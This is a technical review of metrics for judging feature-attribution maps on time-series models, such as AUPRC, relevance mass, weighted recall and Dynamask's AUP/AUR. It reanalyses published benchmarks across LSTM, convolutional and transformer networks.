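The precision-recall curve covers every k at once by plotting precision against recall as the list grows. The area under it, known as AUPRC or AUC-PR, reaches 1 only if every relevant feature ranks above every irrelevant one. *VUS* (2025), a paper on scoring anomaly detectors, gives two ways to calculate the area. The stepwise method multiplies each increase in recall by the precision at that point:

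⅓ × 1.00 + ⅓ × 0.67 + ⅓ × 0.75 = 0.81

The trapezoidal rule joins the points with straight lines and gives 0.76 if the curve starts at a precision of 1. A paper should therefore state which rule it used.

A related score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. When relevant features are rare, AUROC can be high even if many irrelevant features rank above them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 features are relevant and 50 irrelevant ones rank above all of them. AUROC is 0.95, because 940 of the 990 irrelevant features rank below every relevant one, but the stepwise AUPRC is only 0.10.

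AUPRC has its own difficulty, which is that it depends on how common relevant features are. A random ranking scores about p, the share of all features that are relevant. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, correct for this with

(AUPRC − p) / (1 − p)

which is 0 for a random ranking, 1 for a perfect one and negative for anything worse than random. An AUPRC of 0.5 becomes 0.38 if 20% of the features are relevant, but only 0.17 if 40% are. Without the correction, a network tested on the second kind of data would have an unearned advantage.

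### Relevance mass and rank accuracy

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced two scores for images, along with a planted benchmark. The benchmark has 10,000 computer-generated pictures of 3 to 10 simple objects, and about 140,000 questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The pixels of that sphere are the relevant features. The background is the same plain surface in every picture, so it carries no information about the answer.

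Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total weight that falls on relevant pixels. In the ten-feature example it is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the r top-ranked pixels that are relevant, where r is the number of relevant pixels. It equals both precision and recall at k = r, which are 0.67 in the example.

Only rank accuracy penalises missed features. Mass accuracy is closer to precision, as is a similar score that Zhou and colleagues used for altered images. Arras and colleagues intended mass accuracy to tolerate missed features, because a network may need only part of an object to recognise it.

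About 100,000 of their questions involve several objects, and they found no unique way to decide which of these objects are relevant. One question asks about things the same size as a small brown sphere. Their narrowest mask contains only the sphere, a wider one adds the other small objects, and the widest also includes every shiny object that has to be considered to answer the question. They provide all three masks, and a map's score can depend on which one a researcher picks. They also tried ten ways of combining each pixel's red, green and blue scores and reported the best result for each method, which makes the published scores somewhat optimistic.

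### Weighted recall

Ismail and colleagues score recall by weight instead of by count. They had observed that attribution scores fall roughly exponentially with rank, so two neighbours in the ranking can have very different scores. Their definition is

weighted recall = weight on found relevant features / (weight on found relevant features + weight on missed relevant features)

where a feature counts as found if it scores above a cut-off. Weighted precision is similar, but has the weight on wrongly marked features in place of the weight on missed ones. If the cut falls after the third feature in the example, weighted recall is 1.4/1.5 = 0.93, while ordinary recall is 0.67.

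Weighted recall rewards sparsity, because missed features have low scores by definition and so hardly affect it. In an extreme example, which is not from the paper, a map gives a score of 1 to one of 100 relevant features and 0 to everything else. Weighted recall is 1/(1 + 0) = 1.0, although the map found only 1% of the relevant features. Less extreme maps have the same problem. If ten relevant features have scores of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, each half the one before, finding only the first two gives a weighted recall of 0.75.

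A second problem is that AUR, the area Ismail and colleagues use to summarise weighted recall, can be higher for a worse map. To compute it, they mark features from the top of the ranking until these account for a share d of the map's total weight, and repeat this for values of d from 0 to 100%. If a flawless map spreads all its weight over many relevant features, marking a share d of the weight finds the same share of the relevant weight, so weighted recall equals d and AUR is 0.5. A second map also ranks every relevant feature first, but puts half of its weight on irrelevant ones. The top half of its weight already includes every relevant feature, so its AUR is 0.75. The corresponding area for precision, AUP, is higher for the flawless map, at 1.0 against 0.85.

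A random map would also have an AUR of about 0.5 by this calculation. Ismail and colleagues report AURs between 0.39 and 0.47 for four attribution methods on one type of network. These scores do not mean that the methods found 39% to 47% of the relevant features.

### What Dynamask's AUR measures

Crabbé and van der Schaar use the same abbreviations for different quantities in their tests of Dynamask, the method that fits a mask to a time series. They rescale each map so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1. A feature counts as marked if its rescaled score mᵢ is at least τ, and they calculate ordinary precision P(τ) and recall R(τ) for every cut-off τ between 0 and 1. Then

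AUP = ∫₀¹ P(τ) dτ and AUR = ∫₀¹ R(τ) dτ

This AUR is the average rescaled score of the relevant features. The proof, which is not from the paper, takes three steps. Let [mᵢ ≥ τ] be 1 if feature i is marked at cut-off τ and 0 otherwise, and let the sums run over the r relevant features.

1. Recall at cut-off τ is R(τ) = (1/r) Σ [mᵢ ≥ τ].
2. For a single feature, [mᵢ ≥ τ] is 1 while τ runs from 0 to mᵢ and 0 after that, so its integral is mᵢ.
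3. Adding these integrals gives AUR = (1/r) Σ mᵢ.

For the ten-feature example, AUR is (1.0 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3 = 0.50.

AUR therefore depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. Suppose an attribution gives one relevant feature 1.0, the other nine relevant features 0.1 each and the irrelevant features 0. The ranking is perfect, so recall at 10 and AUPRC are both 1.0, but AUR is (1.0 + 0.9)/10 = 0.19. Taking the square root of every score would leave the ranking unchanged but double AUR to 0.38. Adding one irrelevant feature with a score of 10 would shrink all the other scores during rescaling and reduce AUR to 0.019.

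If a map's scores run from −1 to 1, rescaling them to between 0 and 1 turns a score of zero into 0.5, so features that had no effect look moderately important. Taking absolute values before rescaling avoids this.

AUP is also sensitive to scale. When one feature scores far higher than the rest, it is the only one marked at most cut-offs, so AUP mainly depends on whether that feature is relevant. In the 0.19 example, AUP is 1.0, and it would fall only to 0.95 if 100 irrelevant features had scores of 0.05.

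AUR still indicates how well a reader can see the relevant features at a glance on a heat map with a fixed colour scale, where a feature with a score of 0.1 is almost invisible. But it is a poor measure of which relevant features the attribution found.

### Rereading the rare-feature test

The distinction changes the meaning of one of Dynamask's main results. In the rare-feature test, Crabbé and van der Schaar explained a formula instead of a trained network, so they knew exactly which inputs were relevant. The data had 50 features over 50 time steps. The output was the sum of the squares of five features during the middle half of the series and zero at other times. About 125 of the 2,500 inputs, or 5%, were therefore relevant.

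| Method | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Permutation (swaps in values from other examples) | 1.00 | 0.16 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude from the AURs that Dynamask identified a significantly higher share of the relevant features. A calculation that is not in their paper suggests otherwise. With a baseline of zero, removing a relevant input x lowers the output by x², and removing any other input changes nothing. Occlusion therefore ranks the inputs perfectly, giving x² to the relevant ones and 0 to the rest. Integrated gradients give a relevant input x × ∫₀¹ 2αx dα, which is also x². Shapley values give the same result because the output is the sum of each input's separate contribution.

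The AUR of such a map is the average square divided by the largest square. The inputs were close to normally distributed, and the largest square among 125 normally distributed values is typically about eight times the average. A flawless map should therefore have an AUR of about 1/8, or 0.13. The three methods scored 0.14, which is about what they would score if they had missed nothing.

Dynamask's AUR is higher because its penalty pushes mask values towards 0 or 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar measured how ambiguous the values were using an entropy that is 0 for a value of exactly 0 or 1 and about 0.69 for a value of 0.5. The total across all the relevant inputs was 0.7, out of a maximum of about 87. Nearly every value must therefore have been close to 0 or 1, so an average of 0.58 means that Dynamask kept roughly 58% of the relevant inputs and dropped the rest.

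The dropped inputs were probably those with values near zero, which add almost nothing to the sum. Leaving them out is reasonable in a short explanation, but a list meant to be exhaustive should include them. Dynamask's AUP also benefited because the search considered only masks covering up to 5% of the inputs, which was the true share of relevant inputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose this limit because the error stopped improving near 5%.

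### The state experiment

Dynamask's test on a trained network is harder to interpret. The data came from a process that switches between two hidden states. Each series had three measurements at each of 200 time steps. The label at each step depended on the second measurement in one state and on the third in the other, so exactly one third of the inputs were relevant. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a recurrent network on 800 series and explained its predictions on another 200.

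| Method | AUP | AUR | AUPRC | Inputs with a rescaled score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 32% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 87% |

Integrated gradients have the highest AUR but do much worse on AUP. They gave high scores to most inputs, relevant or not, which raised the average score of the relevant ones. At a cut-off of 0.5, they marked 87% of the inputs as relevant when only 33% were, so their precision can't have been above 0.38.

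The rankings were closer than these figures suggest. Corrected for the share of relevant inputs, AUPRC was 0.78 for Dynamask and 0.69 for integrated gradients. No other method in the comparison had an uncorrected AUPRC above 0.70. Someone using integrated gradients could show the top third of the inputs instead of every input scoring above 0.5, and would lose much less precision than the AUP implies.

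Some of the attributions counted as errors may also have accurately reflected what the network used. The network didn't receive the hidden state, so it had to infer from the readings which measurement mattered. The third measurement averages 0.5 in one state and −1.5 in the other, which makes it a useful clue to the state even when the label doesn't depend on it directly. The benchmark counts it as irrelevant at those moments, so an attribution that correctly included it would lose precision.

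### What recent papers report

Oublal and colleagues still used AUP and AUR, as Dynamask defines them, in their 2026 tests of TimeSAE, which explains predictions through learned patterns. They added AUPRC and a removal-based score, the squared change in the network's output after they switch off the relevant patterns. The full method's recall of 0.69 on synthetic data was an AUR. Its AUP was 0.71 and its AUPRC was 0.74.

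Their results show that the choice of score can change which version of a method looks better. They trained one version of TimeSAE without a term that uses altered predictions, and another without a term that keeps patterns consistent in new combinations. The first version had the lower AUPRC (0.64 against 0.70) but the higher removal score (1.91 against 1.61).

Others have moved away from AUP and AUR. In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) use AUPRC for synthetic data, with a score of 0.94 on one dataset, and masking for real data. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) object to planted answers because nothing guarantees that the network uses them. They also object to removing all the top-ranked points at once, the usual alternative, because points that raise the output and points that lower it can cancel out.

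The replacement metric, cumulative prediction difference, removes points one at a time and adds up the size of each change in the output. If one point contributes +0.3 and another −0.3, removing both together changes nothing, but removing them one at a time gives a total of 0.6. A companion score does the same for the lowest-ranked points, where smaller changes are better.

The two approaches reversed the order of methods on hospital data. When Jang and colleagues masked the top 10% of points, integrated gradients ranked by signed score did best, leaving 85.5% of predictions unchanged (lower is better), while ranking by absolute size left 97.4% unchanged. By cumulative difference, the absolute ranking did better, scoring 0.342 to the signed ranking's 0.248. Jang and colleagues warn that a method could inflate its cumulative difference by alternating positive and negative points. More importantly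 for recall, this score can't measure how many relevant features a method missed, because it is computed without a list of them.

Baer and colleagues tested whether removal-based scores broadly agree with planted answers, using eight synthetic datasets with two classes each. Every series was noise plus one short pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, and the pattern in class 1 was either twice as strong or twice as long as in class 0. They applied gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion to two convolutional networks. The removal-based score was the network's confidence after removing the lowest-scored points minus its confidence after removing the highest-scored ones, averaged over the removal steps.

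Corrected AUPRC was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the removal-based score was higher for class 0 in six. When occlusion was applied to one network on waves that differed in strength, corrected AUPRC was 0.31 for class 0 and 0.68 for class 1. The removal-based scores, with removed values replaced by zeros, were 0.56 for class 0 and 0.23 for class 1. The rank correlation between the two scores, computed within each dataset and class, ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

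Missingness bias could explain part of the disagreement, since it can affect the two classes in opposite ways. The planted answers may also contribute to it. When the pattern was a raised level, the attributions seemed to concentrate on the moments when the level changed, and Baer and colleagues point out that a network may need only those moments. Integrated gradients had a corrected AUPRC of −0.10 for the longer raised level, which is worse than random, but an attribution limited to the two edges could have been faithful.

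### Tools for planted time series

Researchers have mostly written their own code to generate such data, which makes results hard to compare. Baer's (2026) shared package, *xaitimesynth*, adds patterns to a background signal and records where they are. It calculates AUPRC and AUROC, with an optional correction for the share of relevant features, as well as relevance mass and rank accuracy. It also includes the pointing game, which checks only whether the highest score falls on a relevant feature. Another metric standardises the map by its mean and standard deviation, then averages the relevant features' scores. This metric closely resembles Dynamask's AUR and depends on scale in a similar way.

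Among the existing packages Baer compares, Quantus has similar scores but mainly for images, and Time Interpret combines scores with attribution methods for time series. Neither package generates time series.

Planting a pattern can also create clues elsewhere in the series, which Baer warns a network may exploit. Standardising each series separately could do this. Suppose the background is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the level is raised for 40% of the time, by 1 in one class and by 2 in the other. Rescaling each series to a standard deviation of 1 shrinks the standard deviation of the surrounding noise to about 0.90 in the first class and 0.71 in the second. A network could then often tell the classes apart without using the raised section, and the list of planted features would be wrong. An experimenter can test for this by training a second network on the background alone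 and checking that it does no better than chance.

### Which scores to report together

Three hypothetical maps show why one number isn't enough. Each covers 1,000 features, of which 100 are relevant. The first gives 1 to a single relevant feature and 0 to the rest. The second gives 1 to one relevant feature, 0.1 to the other 99 and 0 to the irrelevant features. The third gives 1 to every relevant feature, 0.9 to 899 of the irrelevant ones and 0 to the remaining one.

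| Score | One feature only | All found, mostly faint | Nearly everything bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 100 (ties broken at random) | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUPRC, stepwise | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Weighted recall at a cut-off of 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Dynamask's AUP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Dynamask's AUR | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Weighted recall is lowest for the only map that finds every relevant feature and gives no weight to noise. AUR is highest for the map on which a reader could hardly tell signal from noise. Recall at r and relevance mass accuracy together distinguish all three maps, so they are a good basic pair of metrics.

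A paper should also report AUPRC corrected for the share of relevant features, which allows comparison between datasets, and precision and recall at the number of features the reader will see. If it reports AUR, it should also give the average rescaled score of the irrelevant features, since a high AUR means little if they score as high as the relevant ones. All of these metrics should come with the result for a random ranking and separate figures for each class, because an average can hide the fact that a method works for only one class.

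## Testing recall in recurrent, convolutional and transformer models of time series

The remark that some architectures have "more recall" comes from a 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, which compared four networks on time series with planted signals. They found that the choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of attribution method did. Later results support this for precision, but the effect on recall seems to come mostly from one network, the LSTM, and perhaps from how a classifier reads its output.

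### Seventy datasets with a known answer

Every series in the benchmark has 50 features over 50 time steps, or 2,500 readings. The background is one of seven kinds of noise, ranging from independent random values to noisy waves. In most designs, Ismail and colleagues created the signal by adding 1 to a block of readings in one class and subtracting 1 from the block in the other. In two "positional" designs, the class depends on the block's position. Ten designs and seven backgrounds make 70 datasets.

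*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) used the same ten designs and listed the block sizes.

| Design (two versions of each) | Informative time steps | Informative features per step | Share of all readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size box, fixed or moving | 30 | 30 | 36% |
| Small box, fixed or moving | 15 | 15 | 9% |
| Rare time, fixed or moving | 6 | 40 | 9.6% |
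| Rare feature, fixed or moving | 40 | 6 | 9.6% |
| Positional, by time or by feature | 20 | 20 | 16% |

The 2020 paper puts the rare designs below 5%, so the block sizes may have changed between the two papers.

The four networks were an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention (which gives it direct access to earlier readings), a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer. Ismail and colleagues applied ten attribution methods to each, including gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values. As a control, they picked a method at random and shuffled its scores. Their main results cover only networks with accuracy above 95%.

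Ismail and colleagues tested each attribution map by removing the highest-scored readings and measuring how far accuracy fell. The top 100 readings might hold most of one map's total score and little of another's, so they removed readings by their share of the total, in steps of 10%. The number of readings removed therefore varies between maps. If half of one map's score is on 10 readings and half of another's is spread over 500, accuracy may fall further with the second map because more of the series is missing.

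They replaced the removed readings with fresh values from the same noise process, so the altered series still resembled the training data and a fall in accuracy was unlikely to come from unnatural replacements. This is possible only when the experimenter knows what an uninformative reading looks like. In 2021, Ismail and colleagues showed that the choice of replacement changes the results, using handwritten digits on a black background. The accuracy curve differed depending on whether they replaced high-scored pixels with black, replaced them with the average pixel value, or retrained the network after the average-value replacement.

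### What the benchmark found

The network architecture affected precision and recall the most, and the ten attribution methods showed no clear differences overall. With the LSTM, removing the top-scored readings reduced accuracy about as fast as removing random readings, whichever method produced the scores.

Most methods found the right time steps but marked nearly every feature in them. Across the benchmark, Ismail and colleagues observed very high recall and very low precision by feature. In the rare-feature design, for example, only 6 of the 50 features carry signal, so a map that highlights all 50 has a recall of 1 by feature but a precision of only 0.12. Such a map would show an auditor every relevant sensor but would not help separate them from the irrelevant ones.

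A steep fall in accuracy was also a poor indicator of whether a map was right. On the fixed box with the TCN, the area under the accuracy curve was 64.0 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and 68.3 for DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values. A smaller area means a faster fall, so SmoothGrad looked better. But DeepSHAP had the higher AUPR, the area under the curve of weighted precision and recall, at 0.344 compared with 0.294 for SmoothGrad. The two measures also ranked these methods in opposite orders on the moving box.

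### How little of the signal a network needs

High accuracy in this benchmark doesn't require using much of the planted signal. Suppose the background is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier adds up m informative readings and checks whether the total is positive. The total averages m in one class and −m in the other, with a standard deviation of √m, so the classifier is right with probability

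Φ(m/√m) = Φ(√m)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Three readings give an accuracy of 95.8%, already enough to pass the benchmark's threshold, and nine give 99.9%. The full-size box contains 900.

If a network used only nine of these readings and an attribution found exactly those nine, its recall would be 0.01. As long as the attribution finds only planted readings that the network uses,

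recall = (share of the planted readings that the network uses) × (share of those that the attribution finds)

Recall is 0.33 if a network uses 450 of the 900 readings and the attribution finds 300 of them, but also if the network uses only 300 and the attribution finds them all. A difference in recall between networks could therefore come from how many readings each network uses or from what share of those the attribution finds, and the benchmark's scores can't separate the two.

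### Right time steps, wrong features

To test whether the difficulty in identifying informative features was specific to time series, Ismail and colleagues treated each series as a 50 × 50 image and trained an ordinary image network on these images. The network's gradients were highest on readings where both the time step and the feature were informative, whereas the TCN's gradients were high across whole time steps.

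They also reshaped 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and gave them to the TCN as one feature over 784 steps, two features over 392 steps, or 28 features over 28 steps. The maps were clear with one feature and harder to read with two or 28. With one feature, each time step contains only one reading, so a method that finds the right time step has also found the right reading.

Ismail and colleagues left the exact mechanism as an open question. One likely cause is that a TCN's first layer combines all the features at a time step. Take the simplest case, a filter one step wide. If gₜ is the gradient at the filter's output at time t, and wᵢ is the filter's weight for feature i, the gradient for that feature's reading is

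aᵢₜ = wᵢ gₜ

When a time step matters, gₜ is large, and every feature whose weight isn't close to zero gets a high score. Training may leave considerable weights on noisy features, because the task is so easy that these weights hardly affect accuracy. An image network's filters cover only a few neighbouring features, so its gradients can vary more within a time step.

Ismail and colleagues warned that converting a time series into an image often makes the model less accurate and the input much larger, so this isn't a reason to convert every time series.

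### Temporal saliency rescaling

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time and features separately. It works with any attribution method.

1. Compute the ordinary attribution map.
2. Set all the features at one time step to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes in all its scores. The total is the time score of that step. Repeat this for every step.
3. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, mask one feature at a time and add up the changes in the same way to get feature scores.
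4. Multiply the time score by the feature score to get the final score of each reading.

For the benchmark's 50 × 50 series, this takes 2,550 extra maps if every time step passes the threshold, or 300 if a tenth of them do. A faster variant masks each time step once and each feature once across the whole series, which takes 100 extra maps. If integrated gradients uses 50 gradient evaluations per map, the faster variant still needs 5,000 evaluations.

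The published figures are for the TCN with plain gradients.

| Dataset and method | AUPR | AUP | AUR | Area under accuracy curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle box, gradient | 0.331 | 0.328 | 0.457 | 64.9 |
| Middle box, rescaled | 0.399 | 0.381 | 0.471 | 62.2 |
| Moving box, gradient | 0.225 | 0.229 | 0.394 | 95.4 |
| Moving box, rescaled | 0.335 | 0.326 | 0.456 | 84.0 |

Precision improved more than recall, as expected from a method designed to avoid highlighting whole time steps. These figures don't include the random control, so it isn't clear how far the scores are above chance. Rescaling also didn't help SmoothGrad, possibly because its added noise changes the maps even when nothing important is masked.

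The variant that needs less computation multiplies time scores by feature scores, which can highlight the wrong inputs. Suppose a patient's heart rate matters only in the morning and blood pressure only in the evening. Both times and both features get high scores, so the products also highlight heart rate in the evening and blood pressure in the morning, and precision falls to one half. This error doesn't show up in the benchmark because the planted blocks are rectangles, the one shape that a product of time and feature scores describes perfectly.

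### Why LSTM attributions gather at the end

The 2019 experiment showed that an LSTM's gradient shrinks as it propagates back to early readings, a problem known as vanishing saliency. Ismail and colleagues repeated the test in 2021 with the block placed early, in the middle or late in the series. The LSTM's precision and recall rose as the block moved later.

Such a map can still accurately show what the network is sensitive to. Suppose a simple recurrent network has a state that at each step is 0.9 times the previous state plus the sum of 30 features, and it classifies by the sign of the final state. If the signal is in steps 11 to 40 of 50, as in a full-size box, the network almost never makes a mistake. Yet 65% of its gradient falls on the last ten steps, which contain only noise. The gradient is correct, because a change in a late reading moves the final state more than an equal change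 in an early one. The benchmark counts this as a failure because it scores maps by how well they match the signal's location.

Methods that need no gradients, such as occlusion, did no better on the LSTM in the 2020 benchmark, so vanishing gradients can't be the whole explanation. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since replacing one of 900 informative readings hardly changes the output of a network that already gives one class a probability near 1.

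With input-cell attention, the LSTM receives weighted mixtures of all the readings so far at each step, instead of only the current one, so a gradient can reach an early reading directly from a late step. In the 2021 results, adding this attention raised the average AUP for integrated gradients from 0.083 below the random control to 0.188 above it. The LSTM classified at least 99% of test series correctly on every dataset, both with and without attention.

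A saliency map that always highlights the end of a series can look reliable. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) took series from five real datasets, such as heart recordings and electricity demand, and placed each in one of four channels. They filled the rest with noise and moved the real series between the start, middle and end. A consistent method should rank the points of the real series in roughly the same order each time.

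They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On the heart recordings with integrated gradients, τ was 0.95 for the LSTM, 0.13 for a TCN and 0.32 for a transformer. But the LSTM's maps agreed because they gave high scores to the last time steps regardless of where the real series was.

Recall, by contrast, depended heavily on the architecture with feature ablation, a form of occlusion, but hardly at all with integrated gradients. With the series at the start and feature ablation, recall averaged over the five datasets was 0.34 for the LSTM, 0.64 for the TCN and 0.83 for the transformer. With integrated gradients, the three averages were between 0.26 and 0.29. A method would get a recall of about 0.25 by finding the right time steps and then choosing among the four channels at random.

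These figures call for some caution because Balestra and colleagues didn't report the networks' accuracy. Their recall values for the middle and end positions are also identical in every row, which suggests an error in the table, so the averages above use only the start position.

### What saliency-guided training changed

A different approach is to train the network so that its attributions become clearer. For each training example, saliency-guided training finds the k readings with the lowest gradients, replaces them with random values, and penalises the network if its output changes. The loss is

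classification error + λ × KL(output for x ‖ output for masked x)

where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ismail and colleagues set λ to 1 throughout.

The table shows the 2021 results for integrated gradients, averaged over the ten designs. Each figure is the difference from the random control, so a negative value means the method did worse than random.

| Network | AUP, ordinary training | AUP, guided | AUR, ordinary training | AUR, guided |
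|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.083 | −0.024 | 0.062 | 0.121 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.185 | 0.198 |
| TCN | 0.233 | 0.291 | 0.191 | 0.210 |
| Transformer | 0.061 | 0.044 | 0.182 | 0.176 |

Guided training helped the TCN and the LSTM with input-cell attention, both of which already did well. It also removed the ordinary LSTM's bias toward late signals, though that model's precision remained slightly worse than random. It did little for the transformer. The paper says that the transformer's recall improved, but average AUR rose by at most 0.002 for two of the six methods and fell for the other four. The paper calls transformers the least interpretable of the networks, although without guided training the ordinary LSTM scored lower on both measures with every method.

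The LSTM's results also show why AUR can be misleading. On the fixed full-size box, the gradient's AUP was 0.280 below random. A random map's precision there is about 0.36, so the LSTM's was at most about 0.08. But its AUR was 0.072 above random, because weighted recall gives little weight to missed features.

Guided training may also change which readings the network uses, because the penalty discourages dependence on the masked readings. It could make the network rely on fewer readings as well as making the map less noisy. As with Sum-of-Parts, the new network's maps therefore can't explain the original network's past decisions. Fine-tuning an existing network has the same problem, and it was less effective on handwritten digits, where it reduced the area under the accuracy curve from 3,360 to 2,259, compared with 1,818 for guided training from scratch.

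Choosing k is also difficult. On the synthetic data it ranged from 2% to 90% of the readings, depending on the network and the design. Ismail and colleagues say that the right value depends on how much of the input is irrelevant, which is usually unknown for real data. The method also doubles memory use, and on a set of small photographs each pass through the data took 75 seconds instead of 24.

### Whether the architecture effect holds

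In a rough check against the 2021 figures, the claim that architecture matters more than method mostly holds for precision. With ordinary training and integrated gradients, the networks' average AUPs differed by up to 0.32. Switching methods changed the TCN's AUP by only 0.18 and the LSTM's by 0.03.

Architecture's effect on recall comes mainly from the LSTM. With integrated gradients, the other three networks had almost equal AURs, at 0.182 to 0.191 above random. The TCN's AUR ranged from 0.046 to 0.202 depending on the attribution method. Someone choosing between a TCN and a transformer would therefore have gained far more AUR by picking a better attribution method than by switching networks.

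The results are even less favourable in a newer benchmark, *ChaosMining* (Shi, Kan and colleagues, 2024), which trained networks to recognise 35 spoken commands in ten-channel recordings. Only the first channel contained speech. The other nine contained random noise or rainforest animal sounds. The benchmark adds up the absolute attribution scores in each channel and measures how strongly they favour the speech channel. Picking a channel at random would score about 0.10. The results with random noise were as follows.

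| Network | Accuracy | Gradient | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 67% | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| LSTM | 74% | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| TCN | 81% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Transformer | 23% | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity for a baseline input. The LSTM had the worst maps in the earlier benchmark but the best gradient map here. Among the three networks that learned the task reasonably well, the gradient scores differed by only 0.04, while the LSTM's score ranged from 0.26 to 0.68 depending on the method. With animal sounds in the other channels, the LSTM's gradient lead was larger, at 0.81 against 0.72 for the TCN.

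Two features of the experiment probably explain the LSTM's recovery. The metric adds up each channel over time, so a map that marks only the end of the speech channel still gets a full score. The classifier also takes each hidden unit's highest value across all time steps, rather than only its final value, so a gradient can enter the network at the step where that value occurs without passing through all the later ones. Vanishing saliency may therefore depend as much on how the classifier uses the LSTM's hidden states as on the LSTM itself. Nobody has tested this by changing only that part of the network in the 2020 benchmark, though the experiment would be fairly easy to run.

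The transformer's low scores are weak evidence about transformers in general, since this one was right only 23% of the time. Across their experiments, Shi and colleagues found that attributions were better when the network predicted better. When they moved the speech to a random channel in each recording, none of the networks learned the task, so the researchers dropped those conditions. If one network has learned a task and another largely hasn't, comparing their maps can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training success.

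Recent work also shows that the choice of attribution method can matter a great deal on a single network. In *SHAPEX*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on a transformer, an LSTM, a convolutional network and MultiRocket, a classifier based on many fixed filters. Their main results are for the transformer. SHAPEX learns short characteristic patterns, called shapelets, uses them to divide a series into segments, and computes a Shapley value for each segment. It replaces a removed segment with a straight line between its ends to avoid sudden jumps.

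On heart recordings, AUPRC for the same transformer ranged from 0.30 with the weakest method to 0.72 with SHAPEX. Integrated gradients scored 0.42. These series have only one feature, so the result doesn't show whether SHAPEX avoids marking every feature in a time step. The reference answer is the part of the heartbeat that doctors consider important, and the transformer may not use all of it. SHAPEX also learns its shapelets from the true labels, so they can guide it towards clinically useful segments before it queries the network.

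A test by Huang and colleagues shows that AUR can rise without much improvement in ranking. When they used the shapelet matches directly as scores instead of calculating a value for each segment, AUR dropped from 0.70 to 0.38, but AUPRC dropped only from 0.72 to 0.70. Scoring whole segments mostly gave the relevant points higher scores and changed their order much less.

None of these comparisons includes a state-space model, a newer kind of recurrent network that also carries a summary forward from step to step. In a simple version with a single state, the state at time t is a times the previous state plus b times the current reading, and the output is c times the final state. The gradient for a reading s steps before the end is then

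c aˢ b

With a = 0.9, about 0.2% of the gradient remains after 60 steps, as in an LSTM whose forget gate stays at 0.9, while with a = 0.999, 94% remains. State-space models could therefore show the LSTM's bias towards late readings or almost none of it, depending on the values of a they learn.

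## Scoring sparsity and comparing networks fairly

When the relevant features are unknown, researchers usually use removal-based scores, which also depend on how many features the network uses. A network that relies on three words loses confidence after fewer removals than one that relies on thirty, even if both attributions are perfect. Comparing two architectures by these scores can therefore reward sparsity instead of faithfulness.

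### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of features that score above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.15, the count is three for a spread-out attribution over four features, (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4), and two for a concentrated one, (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2). With a cut-off of 0.05, the counts are four and three.

The Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, needs no cut-off. With the d scores sorted from the smallest, v₁, to the largest,

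Gini = Σ (2i − d − 1) vᵢ / (d Σ vᵢ)

The index is (−3 × 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.3 + 3 × 0.4)/4 = 0.25 for the spread-out attribution and 0.55 for the concentrated one. If k of the d features share all the weight equally, the index is 1 − k/d. An attribution with all its weight on one feature therefore scores 1 − 1/d, which is only 0.75 with four features but 0.999 with a thousand.

Entropy treats each score as a share pᵢ of the total weight:

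H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The effective number of features is e^H. It equals k when k features share the weight equally, which makes it easier to interpret than the entropy H.

The mass-around-zero measure comes from computer security research. It divides every score by the largest absolute score and records the share of features whose rescaled scores lie within a distance r of zero. The area under this curve, as r goes from 0 to 1, equals one minus the average absolute rescaled score.

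| Measure | Spread-out attribution | Concentrated attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Features above 0.15 | 3 | 2 |
| Gini index | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Entropy | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| Effective number of features | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Mass around zero (area) | 0.38 | 0.64 |

All five measures agree here, but they can diverge when inputs differ in size. The Gini index describes the share of the input that carries the weight, while the effective number describes how many features carry it. Suppose one map puts equal weight on 4 of an image's 196 patches, and another puts equal weight on the 1,024 pixels inside those patches. Both maps have a Gini index of 0.98, but the effective number is 4 for the first and 1,024 for the second. If a sentence is lengthened with words that receive no weight, the Gini index rises and the effective number stays the same.

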